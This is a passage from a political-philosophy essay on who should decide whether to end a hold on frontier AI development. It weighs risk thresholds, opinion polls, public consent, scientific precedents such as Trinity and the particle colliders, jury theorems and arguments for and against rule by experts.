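*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework zero for its process for defining how much risk to tolerate. The assessment found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level would be acceptable, or had considered how its approach compared with norms in other industries. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of directly pursuing AI with general, human-like abilities, but this leaves open what counts as acceptable.

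An Australian survey did ask the public about particular numbers. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports the answers of 933 people:

- 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even 50-year delays.
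- Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

These answers differ widely from Bostrom's figures. A ten-year delay that cuts the risk by 4.5 percentage points reduces it by an average of 0.45 points a year, so the 80% must think that a year of waiting is a smaller loss than 0.45% of L. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, and we count only the years of life of people now alive, 20 extra years would justify a risk of up to 33%, but half the respondents rejected a risk of 1%. They may have been thinking of their children or doubting that the benefits would arrive, or they may dislike gambling with everyone's lives.

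The survey is weaker evidence for an exact threshold. Noetel gives the risk of death in commercial aviation as 1 in 30 million per flight, so a 1% risk of death equals the risk of taking 300,000 flights. Yet about half the respondents didn't refuse that risk when the question included large benefits, and most of them must also have been among the 94% who wanted aviation-level safety. People's answers evidently depend on whether they are told what they would get in return. They also answered before the incidents of summer 2026, since the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to November 2025.

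Regulators of other dangerous technologies do use numerical limits. The benchmark for American nuclear plants is one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and aircraft designers have to show that any failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than once per billion flight hours. These accidents would leave nearly everyone in the world alive, which is a reason to demand a far lower probability for an AI catastrophe. But AI might also bring much larger benefits than another power station, and the formula accounts for both the harm and the benefits. Regulators can also check their aviation figures against millions of flights a year, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes to check an estimate against.

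In the largest survey on the subject, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how to set an acceptable level of risk, but not what that level should be. They invited 379 specialists in autumn 2024, mostly from a network run by the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone rated every statement.

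They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), leaned against leaving it to governments alone (−0.42), and supported panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They wanted input from academic and research institutions (1.43) more than from the general public (0.66), and some cautioned that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That concern is fair when the task is to estimate p, but weaker when the task is to choose how much risk to run.

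The specialists gave mild and almost equal support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about inferring them from the risks people run in everyday life, such as driving (−0.02). They agreed that a system should be unacceptable above some level of risk (1.25). But they were, on average, neutral about whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a system's deployment (0), mainly because they didn't trust current methods of estimating the risk.

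## The argument that a risk to everyone needs public consent

A surgeon may be right that an operation is worth the risk, but she can't start until the patient agrees. If ending a capability hold is like Bostrom's risky surgery, the patient is everyone in the world. The argument from consent takes this seriously:

1. Ending the hold would expose everyone to a risk of death or disempowerment, meaning a lasting loss of control over their future to AI systems or to whoever commands them.
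2. Nobody may expose people to a grave risk without their consent or an adequate substitute for it.
3. Developers and experts can't supply consent, or a substitute, on behalf of everyone else.
4. A public procedure can.
5. So the resumption decision needs a public procedure.

The argument fails without the fourth premise, that some procedure can supply consent or a substitute for it. If none could, the other premises would lead to a permanent ban.

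Some people who build frontier AI accept the premise that it poses a risk to everyone. Common Dreams quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, who calls the risk from present models low but puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. One cautious step up in capability would presumably add much less risk than that, so the argument applies more clearly to lifting a pause entirely than to lifting it partly.

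### Four kinds of consent

A patient gives actual consent to an operation when she knows the risk, could refuse, and signs the form. Tacit consent comes from conduct, as when someone accepts a chess club's rules by joining. Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to if someone could ask, and doctors rely on it when an unconscious patient needs emergency surgery. Representative consent comes from someone the person has authorised, such as a lawyer or, more loosely, a member of parliament.

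The public can't be said to have tacitly consented to this risk, because tacit consent counts only if people can refuse without undue hardship, and nobody can escape a risk to everyone by moving away. In 1748 David Hume made the same objection to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Using a chatbot isn't tacit consent either, because giving it up wouldn't make the user any safer.

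The table shows what each way of deciding could supply instead.

| Procedure | Who would actually consent | What it could offer everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum | People who vote yes | An equal vote, but not consent |
| Legislature | Members who vote yes | Representative consent |
| Citizens' assembly | Members who vote yes, perhaps a hundred people | Evidence of hypothetical consent, since it shows what people like them accept after hearing the arguments |
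| Expert body | Members who vote yes | Representative consent at second hand, if a legislature gave it the decision |
| Double approval | Depends on the public body | Whatever the public body could offer, because a safety certificate adds information but not consent |
| AI company | Its directors, and perhaps its staff | Nothing |

A legislature's consent on behalf of voters is weaker than a lawyer's on behalf of a client. A client chooses her lawyer and can dismiss him at any time, but many voters have a representative they voted against, and hardly any of them chose a candidate because of AI. Voters may also distrust every candidate. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 American adults in which 39% said they could trust neither main party to do a good job of handling AI.

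### Whether everyone must agree

Read strictly, the second premise would forbid almost everything. Someone who drives to the shops slightly raises the chance that a stranger will die, without the stranger's consent. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, recognised this as a serious problem for anyone who, like him, starts from individual rights. They could say that only a large enough chance of harm violates someone's rights, but they would then have to say how large, which a theory of rights doesn't specify.

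The philosopher Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something outweighs it. A fair social system of risk-taking can outweigh it if the system works to the advantage of the person at risk. For example, drivers endanger me, but I may drive too, and lorries supply the shops where I buy food. I never agreed to any particular driver's journey, but I have no complaint against the system if it treats me fairly and leaves me better off.

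Hansson requires that each person benefit, which is stricter than requiring total benefits to exceed total risks. In his talk *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), he listed weighing these totals against each other as one of the myths. Frontier AI currently does badly on his test. The risk isn't mutual, because a farmer in Malawi can't build a frontier model and endanger OpenAI's staff in return. The farmer might still gain from cheap medical advice or better seeds, but nobody has guaranteed this. Hansson's test therefore supports the conditions in Sanders's data centre bill about sharing economic gains.

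But Hansson's test might also be met without a vote. If fairness depends only on how a system distributes risks and benefits, a wise official could design a fair system and impose it. The best reply is that people disagree about what counts as a benefit. Some would accept a small risk of catastrophe to cure dementia, and others think a world run largely by machines would be a loss even if it were safe. An official who settles that question for them leaves out part of what they care about. The case for a public procedure rests on this disagreement as well as on the size of the risk.

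### Two risks that scientists settled themselves

Another way to rescue the second premise is to restrict it to risks that aren't negligible. Somebody must then judge which risks are negligible, and twice in the last century scientists made that judgment about a danger to the whole world.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it couldn't, because the hot gas would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion released it. Their colleagues on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb, went over the question again before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. Nobody consulted the public, which didn't know the bomb existed.

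Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had come out above about three in a million, according to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, that risk equals nearly 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe insisted that there had never been any real chance of destroying the world. But if Buck's account is accurate, Compton chose a risk threshold for all of humanity without asking anyone outside the project.

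The physicists were right about the atmosphere. But when Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in 1946, they called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. In 1954, weapons designers misjudged how one form of lithium would behave in Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll. They expected the bomb to release about 6 megatons, and it released 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

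Particle physicists faced a similar question in 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Critics feared that it could make a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review the danger. Their most persuasive argument was that cosmic rays have been causing comparable collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The laboratory published the review and began collisions the next year.

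CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, did much the same for its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In 2008 five physicists, four of them from CERN, calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of the collisions in about 100,000 LHC programmes. A committee of outside scientists endorsed their report. Opponents sued in Hawaii to stop the machine, but the judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction. Governments had paid for both colliders, so representatives had in a sense approved them, but they were voting on physics budgets, not on whether to accept a risk to the planet.

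It would be odd to conclude that CERN should have held a world referendum. If the physicists were right, there was nothing to consent to. Still, the exemption for negligible risks gives specialists a lot of power, because they decide when nobody else needs to. One group of physicists put the upper limit on the chance of a disaster at RHIC at about one in 50 million. That sounds negligible, but for six billion people it allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the physicist Adrian Kent argued in 2004 that a limit of that kind wasn't nearly strict enough. (Nearly all physicists thought the true risk was far below the limit.)

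The collider decisions are defensible because cosmic rays had already produced similar collisions many times without disaster, and an outsider could follow that argument without trusting the laboratory's theories. Alignment researchers have no comparable evidence, since no more capable AI systems exist for them to observe. When someone in Hubinger's position puts the risk above 10%, nobody can plausibly call it negligible, so the exemption doesn't apply. It might apply later if researchers found an argument about alignment that was as strong and as easy to check as the cosmic-ray argument.

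### Patients who never agreed to wait

Continued delay also harms people who didn't agree to it, including anyone who dies of a disease that better AI would have cured. If ending the hold needs their consent, perhaps keeping it does too. The argument would then rule out both options, so it couldn't be used to choose between them.

Defenders of the argument can reply that harming people differs from failing to help them. A patient with a fatal disease may try a dangerous drug, but he may not endanger his neighbours to get it. A hold stops some people from endangering everyone else, and nobody has a right to a cure that requires endangering others. This reply is good when applied to companies and individual patients, but weaker when applied to a government, which has chosen to keep a prohibition in force and has to justify it to the people who lose by it.

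Nozick thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to those who lose by the ban. If a town doesn't let people with epilepsy drive, it should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. He didn't extend this to someone who wants to play Russian roulette with other people's heads. AI companies that want to train a dangerous model look more like the roulette player, while the patients look more like the people with epilepsy. On this reasoning, a government that maintains a hold might owe the patients something, such as more money for medical research with the AI systems it still permits.

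The objection also makes it harder to defend automatic delay, the default in most current proposals. If resuming and waiting both put people at risk, a public body ought to decide on both, for instance by voting every year on whether to renew the pause.

### People who vote no

If 55% of voters choose to resume frontier AI development, the other 45% have refused consent but still bear the risk. A majority usually can't consent on behalf of a minority. If three of four people in a lift want to handle explosives, the fourth hasn't agreed to it.

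People cannot each choose separately, however, because either everyone lives with more capable AI or nobody does. When they disagree, a vote at least gives each person the same influence over the shared outcome, while requiring unanimity would let one person in eight billion prolong the delay for everyone else. A majority that votes to resume also endangers itself, so it has some reason to be careful, although the old and the sick have less to lose than the young.

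This reply is sound, but it changes the argument. A fair vote gives the losing side a reason to accept the result, which makes the result legitimate but does not mean they consented to it. The second premise therefore needs the words "or an adequate substitute", and the argument then depends almost entirely on what counts as adequate. A vote might have to meet further conditions, such as a two-thirds majority. That would leave fewer people facing a risk they had refused, but it would also let 34% of voters prolong the hold for everyone.

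### Whether hypothetical consent adds anything

Someone could argue that the vote is unnecessary because all reasonable people would agree to resume if they understood the evidence. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of reasoning on the grounds that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, even a weak one. Suppose an official says that people would accept a 0.1% risk because the benefits are so large. This argument depends entirely on the size of the benefits, so the official could have called the risk reasonable without mentioning consent.

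Yet asking what each person would accept can give a different answer from adding up benefits. The 97% of people who would die in the deal Bostrom's reader described would never agree to it, however many years of life it added in total. If hypothetical consent has to come from every person, it rules out bargains in which a few people gain enormously and the others are harmed.

An official who claims that informed people would agree to resume development can test this by informing a group of people and asking them, as a citizens' assembly does. If the members hear the evidence and still refuse, the official should reconsider.

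### Whose consent counts

About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, so an American referendum would leave out the other 96% of the people at risk. Whether that matters depends on who is entitled to take part in a decision.

One argument for public consent rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute its appeal to its simplicity. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, thinks it expresses a basic intuition about what democracy is good for, since people without a say are likely to be subject to forces they have little or no control over.

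The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to limit. The political philosopher Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, points out that whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, which depends on who votes. To avoid this circularity, he includes everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. But nearly any decision could affect nearly anyone, so the principle would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Many readers reject the principle for this reason, but it is hardly a problem for a decision about frontier AI, because a catastrophe could reach everyone.

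A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives the vote only to people whom a law binds. Brazilians would have no claim to vote on an American law that lets American companies resume frontier development, because the law wouldn't bind anyone in Brazil. That seems a poor reason to ignore them if the result could kill them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct the principle as sympathetically as they can, but conclude that it still has serious difficulties and might work best as one part of the all-affected principle.

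Even if everyone has a claim to take part, some people may have a stronger claim than others. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that gives people more voting weight the more a decision affects their interests. But to choose a formula for weighing a young person's remaining years against an old person's need for a cure, people would first have to answer the questions about value that the vote was meant to settle. Equal votes ignore these differences in stakes but are easier to defend.

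No existing institution could hold a worldwide vote, though a global citizens' assembly could consult a small sample of people. Countries could agree to resume only together, which would give people in other countries a say through their governments, but it would also give a veto to governments that their own people never chose. Goodin's second-best options include limiting what one country may do to outsiders and compensating them. Compensation cannot help people who have died, so limits matter more in this case.

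Future people can't consent, and a decision to resume would change which people come to exist. Somebody could speak for them, as Wales's commissioner for future generations does, but would have to guess what they want. They might be grateful for AI that ended poverty before they were born. If everyone died, they would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether that wrongs anyone. The case for counting future people is clearer if AI disempowers humanity without killing everyone, because people would then live in a world whose most important decision others had already made for them.

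### What polls have found

Campaigners for a ban often cite polls as a sign of what the public would agree to. The best-known, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), accompanied the Statement on Superintelligence. The pollster, Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), people first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. They also rated lists of possible benefits and risks.

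Most respondents (64%) opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30% who said never and 34% who wanted confirmation of safety first. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible, which the Institute describes as support for the status quo. Its president, Max Tegmark, said in Hardin's press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% includes people who were ambivalent or unsure, and about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, which could also fairly be called the status quo.

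If an expert body certified that superhuman AI was safe before a decision to resume, and everyone in the 34% believed it, support for development would rise from 16% to 50%, with 30% still against and the rest undecided. That might win a referendum, but it is doubtful whether it would amount to "strong public buy-in".

Later polls have mostly found that Americans want AI to slow down, but their results differ on stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that people wanted to slow development but not to stop it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options, including slowing development and stopping it. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covered only pace, as AP-NORC's poll did. Data for Progress asked about superintelligence in a poll on the Sanders–Casar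 bill, as did Bryson Gillette in a new survey that Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

| Poll (all 2026) | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | How fast AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| AP-NORC, September (Labow) | How fast AI is developing in the US | 64% too quickly, a quarter about right, 8% too slowly |
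| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | What US AI companies should do | 30% "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", 47% slow down |
| Data for Progress, September (Common Dreams) | Whether to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, September (Mousicos) | Whether companies should build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% oppose |

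In the same month, 68% of likely voters supported a pause and a ban, but only 30% of adults chose to stop. The samples differ, but the answer options probably explain more of the gap. People who had to say yes or no to the bill couldn't choose a slowdown instead. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found the same effect in June when it asked about banning a local data centre. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards.

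Even a perfectly worded poll wouldn't be consent. Consent is permission for a particular act, and these questions were about AI in general, with no stated probability of catastrophe and no safety case to read. Respondents weren't giving permission, because no decision depended on their answers. Nobody had authorised these 2,000 people to decide for the country either, however representative they were. People can also tell a pollster that they support two incompatible policies, though as voters they would have to choose between them. Among the AI workers in Bryson Gillette's 2025 sample, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both.

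Polls are more useful as evidence that consent is missing. If most people say they oppose a technology, its developers can hardly claim that everyone would agree to it. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the opposition. Bryson Gillette tested people on what current AI can do, and 72% of high scorers wanted superhuman AI banned or delayed until it is safe, compared with 49% of low scorers.

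The 2025 poll also asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second, independent scientific organisations third, and technology companies fourth. If that is what people want, they could authorise scientists to decide for them, as a patient can tell a surgeon to do whatever she thinks best. The scientists' right to decide would then come from the public.

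## The argument that those who know most should decide

Some people would let experts decide whether or not the public had asked them to. Philosophers call this epistocracy, rule by those who know most. The idea is old: Plato wanted philosophers to be kings, and John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes. Applied to the resumption decision, the argument is short:

1. Experts would make the decision better than anyone else.
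2. Whoever would make a decision better should make it.
3. So experts should decide whether to end the hold.

One premise, that experts would decide better, is mostly factual and doesn't depend on whether anyone wants them in charge. The other, that those who would decide better should decide, is a moral claim that could be false even if experts never made a mistake.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

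In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about how often groups are right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it concerns majority votes on questions with two possible answers, such as guilty or innocent. It assumes that each voter has the same probability p of being right and that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's any more likely.

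Take three experts who are each right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, which is better than any one of them. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

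where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

| Group | Each member is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 experts | 80% | 90% |
| 9 experts | 80% | 98% |
| 101 lay people | 55% | 84% |
| 1,001 lay people | 55% | 99.9% |
| 101 lay people | 45% | 16% |
| 1,001 lay people | 45% | 0.1% |

Nine experts easily beat 101 lay people, but a little over 400 lay people who are right 55% of the time would match them, as would about 11,000 who are right 51% of the time. On these assumptions, a referendum would almost always reach the right answer if voters were right even slightly more than half the time, and almost always the wrong one if they were right slightly less than half the time. The theorem therefore favours experts over a referendum only if the ordinary voter does no better than chance.

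Nobody knows whether voters would do better or worse than random on alignment. The philosopher Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, cites research on voters' systematic errors about economics and concludes that, if that research is right, voters do worse than random in choosing leaders and policies. Alignment is less familiar than economics, so people may have fewer settled errors about it, but they also have less information to judge it by. The 80% figure for experts is just as much a guess, because there are no past resumption decisions to check it against.

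The theorem also applies only to questions that have a right answer. Whether the probability of catastrophe is below 1% is such a question, but whether to resume development becomes one only after somebody has chosen the risk threshold.

Majority voting also treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, which seems wrong when one is a needless delay and the other might kill everyone. Suppose the nine experts may approve a system only if at least seven of them call it safe. They would then approve an unsafe system about 0.03% of the time, compared with 2% under a simple majority, but they would reject a safe one 26% of the time. The stricter rule is better if wrongly resuming is far worse than wrongly waiting.

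### When everyone relies on the same test

AI experts read the same papers and use many of the same tests, so their mistakes aren't independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one flawed test misleads all nine experts. If that doesn't happen, the majority has a 98% chance of being right, so its overall chance is 0.8 × 98%, or about 78%. Appointing more experts barely helps, because even with a thousand of them the overall chance could never exceed 80%.

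The seven-of-nine rule doesn't help with this either. If the flawed test makes an unsafe system look safe, all nine experts approve it, so the chance of approving an unsafe system is still about 20%. A second test that works differently would help. If each test had an independent 20% chance of being misleading, both would be misleading only 4% of the time.

A citizens' assembly that relies on these experts is subject to the same error. If its members follow the majority of the panel, they are right 78% of the time. If they instead question the experts so well that each member becomes 80% reliable whenever the test is sound, the assembly would almost certainly decide correctly in those cases, but it still couldn't be right more than 80% of the time overall.

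A group of 101 uninformed people who are each right 55% of the time would together be right 84% of the time, more often than either, as long as the flawed test had not influenced their judgement. But it is hard to see how they could gain even that much insight into alignment without hearing from anyone who had run the tests. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) calls this a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. People usually become better informed by learning from common sources, which leads them to share those sources' mistakes.

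### Landemore's case for diverse groups

The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks lay groups benefit from having members who think in different ways, an advantage that Condorcet's theorem leaves out. A crossword expert, a mathematician, a poet and a computer scientist may crack a code that five mathematicians cannot, because the five all get stuck in the same place. In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* (2012), she concludes that representatives chosen by lottery could make better decisions than elected ones, even if the elected ones were individually more able.

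She relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. As she states it, the theorem is that under some conditions a random collection of problem solvers does better than a collection of the best ones. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that meets the theorem's conditions. There are four possible plans, a, b, c and d, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. One solver, Ann, can improve a to b and c to d, but not b. Another, Bob, can improve b to c, but not a or c. Working alone from a random plan, Ann ends up with 0.75 on average and Bob with about 0.69, so Ann is the better solver. Five copies of Ann can still get stuck at b. Ann and Bob together always reach d, because each can carry on where the other stops.

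Romaniega objects that this result is built into the assumptions. The theorem assumes that even the best solver sometimes fails, and that for every imperfect plan, somebody can improve it. It then compares a group that contains all the necessary people with a group that amounts to copies of the best solver, so the copies lose. Page has presented the theorem to audiences as showing that 20 random applicants would beat the 20 with the highest test scores, but it doesn't show this, because those 20 are different people rather than copies of one. Nine alignment researchers also differ from one another, although a shared flawed test would make them more alike.

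Romaniega changes the assumptions, for instance by allowing people to disagree and get stuck, and proves an opposite theorem in which the more able group does better. He claims only that the choice of assumptions determines the result, not that his theorem describes real societies. The mathematician Abigail Thompson had already criticised the original theorem in 2014, and several writers have defended it against her.

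Even if the theorem were as important as Landemore thinks, it would fit the resumption decision badly. It assumes that everyone ranks the plans in the same way, but two legislators who agree on the facts may rank resuming and waiting differently. It also requires what Landemore calls an "oracle", an easy and accurate way to tell how good a proposed solution is. When Ann suggests d, Bob has to be able to see that it is better. The main difficulty with alignment is that people can't see whether a solution is better, because a model may look safe when it isn't.

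*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* raises a further problem by showing that yes-or-no decisions can't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes fails, and with one right answer and one wrong one, that means every solver stays with the wrong answer. But it also assumes that at least one solver can always move away from a wrong answer, which contradicts the first assumption.

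Landemore's point is more useful before the final vote, when people are still deciding what a resumption should look like. There are many conditions and safeguards to consider, and someone who has run a hospital or a power station might think of a failure that no computer scientist had considered. Others could often recognise a good objection once they heard it. This is a reason to include such people in the discussion, but it doesn't settle who should have the vote. Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, likewise concludes that diversity alone can't show that democratic deliberation is better than every undemocratic alternative. Landemore acknowledges that her argument is purely theoretical and concerns an ideal type of deliberation.

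So experts would probably be better at the factual part of the decision, but their advantage would be smaller than the jury theorem suggests if they rely on the same evidence.

### Whether being right makes someone the boss

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political questions have correct answers and that some people know more of them than others, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he puts the objection as a question: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist, for example, may know exactly what you should eat without having the right to make you eat it.

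Estlund thinks the question of who should decide can have a good answer, but the answer has to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He leaves the boundaries of that group open. A view can qualify even if it is mistaken, but not if it is crazy or vicious. For example, people can't reject a system of government because it fails to make them king, but they can reject the claim that the Pope knows best, even if that claim is true.

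Estlund (2003), in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, applies this test to Mill's plan. He grants that education helps people to rule well, but educated people might share some bias that does more harm than their education does good. Even if a government corrected the group for race, class and sex, a bias that nobody had noticed might remain. Because this worry isn't unreasonable, the plan fails the test, even if the worry is wrong. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, generalise the point and argue that choosing voters for their observed competence will often itself produce a biased group.

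An outsider could reasonably distrust AI experts' judgment of the danger. Those who work for frontier companies presumably think the work is worth the risk, while others went into alignment research because AI frightened them. Either group might still be right about the danger.

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, agrees that knowledge doesn't give anyone authority over others, but thinks ignorance can disqualify people from having it. He imagines a jury that ignores the trial and convicts the defendant. He argues that nobody should enforce that verdict, even if it happens to be correct and the same jurors decided every other case well. From this he draws the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision made incompetently or by an incompetent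 or morally unreasonable body. He argues that if defendants have a right to a competent jury, citizens have a right to competent voters.

Taken literally, Brennan's principle is about decisions that governments impose by force, whereas ending a hold lifts a restriction. But one of his reasons for it is that nobody should expose other people to undue risk, and that reason clearly covers a careless vote to resume.

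This principle may not do much to support rule by experts, because it only establishes who shouldn't decide. It could also disqualify specialists, such as a brilliant engineer who had never thought about how governments or companies behave under pressure. Brennan's example also weakens the case for letting only specialists decide, because jurors are ordinary people and the imaginary jury's fault is that it didn't listen. A citizens' assembly that spent weeks on the evidence might pass the test, while a referendum in which most voters had read nothing about alignment would probably fail. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Return of the Philosopher King?*, Brennan includes a lottery among the possible forms of epistocracy. The people it picks would have to take part in exercises such as deliberative forums before they could vote.

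Brennan accepts Estlund's requirement for the sake of argument and concludes that democracy and epistocracy are both unjust, though he thinks democracy is worse. A voting exam would draw a disputable line between competent and incompetent people, but so does a minimum voting age, and few people consider that a terrible injustice. He compares letting an incompetent majority decide, by contrast, to enforcing the verdict of a jury that ignored the trial.

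Other critics attack the requirement itself. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's requirement comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Mulligan, a philosopher, argues that objections of Estlund's kind would rule out democracy too. That seems right for the resumption decision, at least if the alternative is a simple majority vote. If one reasonable objection is enough to rule out a procedure, there may be no procedure left. A reasonable person could object to letting specialists with shares in AI companies decide, and could just as reasonably object to a vote by millions of people who had never looked at the evidence.

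Estlund, however, argues only against the idea that superior wisdom is enough by itself to justify giving someone more power. He wasn't trying to show that everyone must have equal power, and he mentions legislators, appointed officials and judges as people whose extra power he might not want to reject.

### Whether extinction changes the answer

Estlund's reply may seem too scrupulous when everyone could die. Suppose an expert panel would be right 98% of the time and a citizens' assembly 84%. Choosing the assembly raises the chance of a wrong decision from 2% to 16%. If a wrong decision might mean extinction, that is an enormous risk to add for the sake of a procedure that more people find acceptable, and having had a say would hardly compensate the people who died. Passengers on a sinking ship follow the person who understands the lifeboats without asking what gives her the authority to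 command them.

But high stakes alone can't give anyone the right to rule. In the sixteenth century, many Catholics and Protestants believed that people with the wrong religion would suffer in hell forever, which is worse than extinction. If high stakes were enough, whichever church was right would have been entitled to govern everyone else, and both sides were sure they were right. Estlund uses Catholics to make a similar point, that people would have to agree on whether Catholicism was true before they could know whether Catholics had a right to rule.

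Unlike damnation, extinction is something people of almost every outlook consider possible and terrible. They could therefore agree to let competent people estimate its probability, much as they let engineers inspect bridges. So the stakes weaken Estlund's reply on the question of what the evidence shows, but not on the question of how much risk to run for the sake of cures or wealth. People with reasonable views disagree about that, and a larger danger makes their disagreement matter more.

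Even on the factual question, someone has to choose the experts. Brennan quotes Estlund's remark that the trick is knowing, and justifying to the public, "which experts to rely on for which issues". Experts disagree so widely about the danger from AI that whoever appoints the panel may decide the outcome.

The comparison with the sinking ship also leaves out the hold already in force. The ship is in harbour, and the question is whether to sail. An officer who thinks the hull is unsound should be able to stop the voyage, but it doesn't follow that one who thinks it is sound may take the passengers to sea against their will. The risk of extinction is therefore a better argument for letting experts block a resumption than for letting them order one. Brennan's list of possible epistocracies includes a similar expert body, which can veto laws but can't pass them.

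### Dahl on nuclear weapons

The closest earlier treatment of the problem is *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, a 1985 book by the American political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl asked whether some decisions had become so complicated and dangerous that democracies should leave them to an elite. He called this guardianship, after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*, and rejected it even for nuclear weapons, where he thought the case for it was strongest. Guardians would need to understand the moral questions, know the technical facts and reliably pursue the public good, and he doubted that anyone met all three requirements.

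In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from the book and given in Chile, Dahl (1985) begins with the moral questions: whether it is permissible to threaten a nuclear war that it would be monstrous to fight, which targets a government could rightly attack, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Strategists had no special training in such questions, and Dahl suspected that their work might even dull their moral sense.

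Dahl also had a low opinion of the experts' practical judgement. American planners had decided to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union did the same, as critics had predicted, and arms control became harder. By 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to one warhead per missile. As late as 1982, the American attack-warning centre had no reliable emergency power supply. Dahl also cites a 1980 review of forecasting in many fields, which found that expertise brought little benefit.

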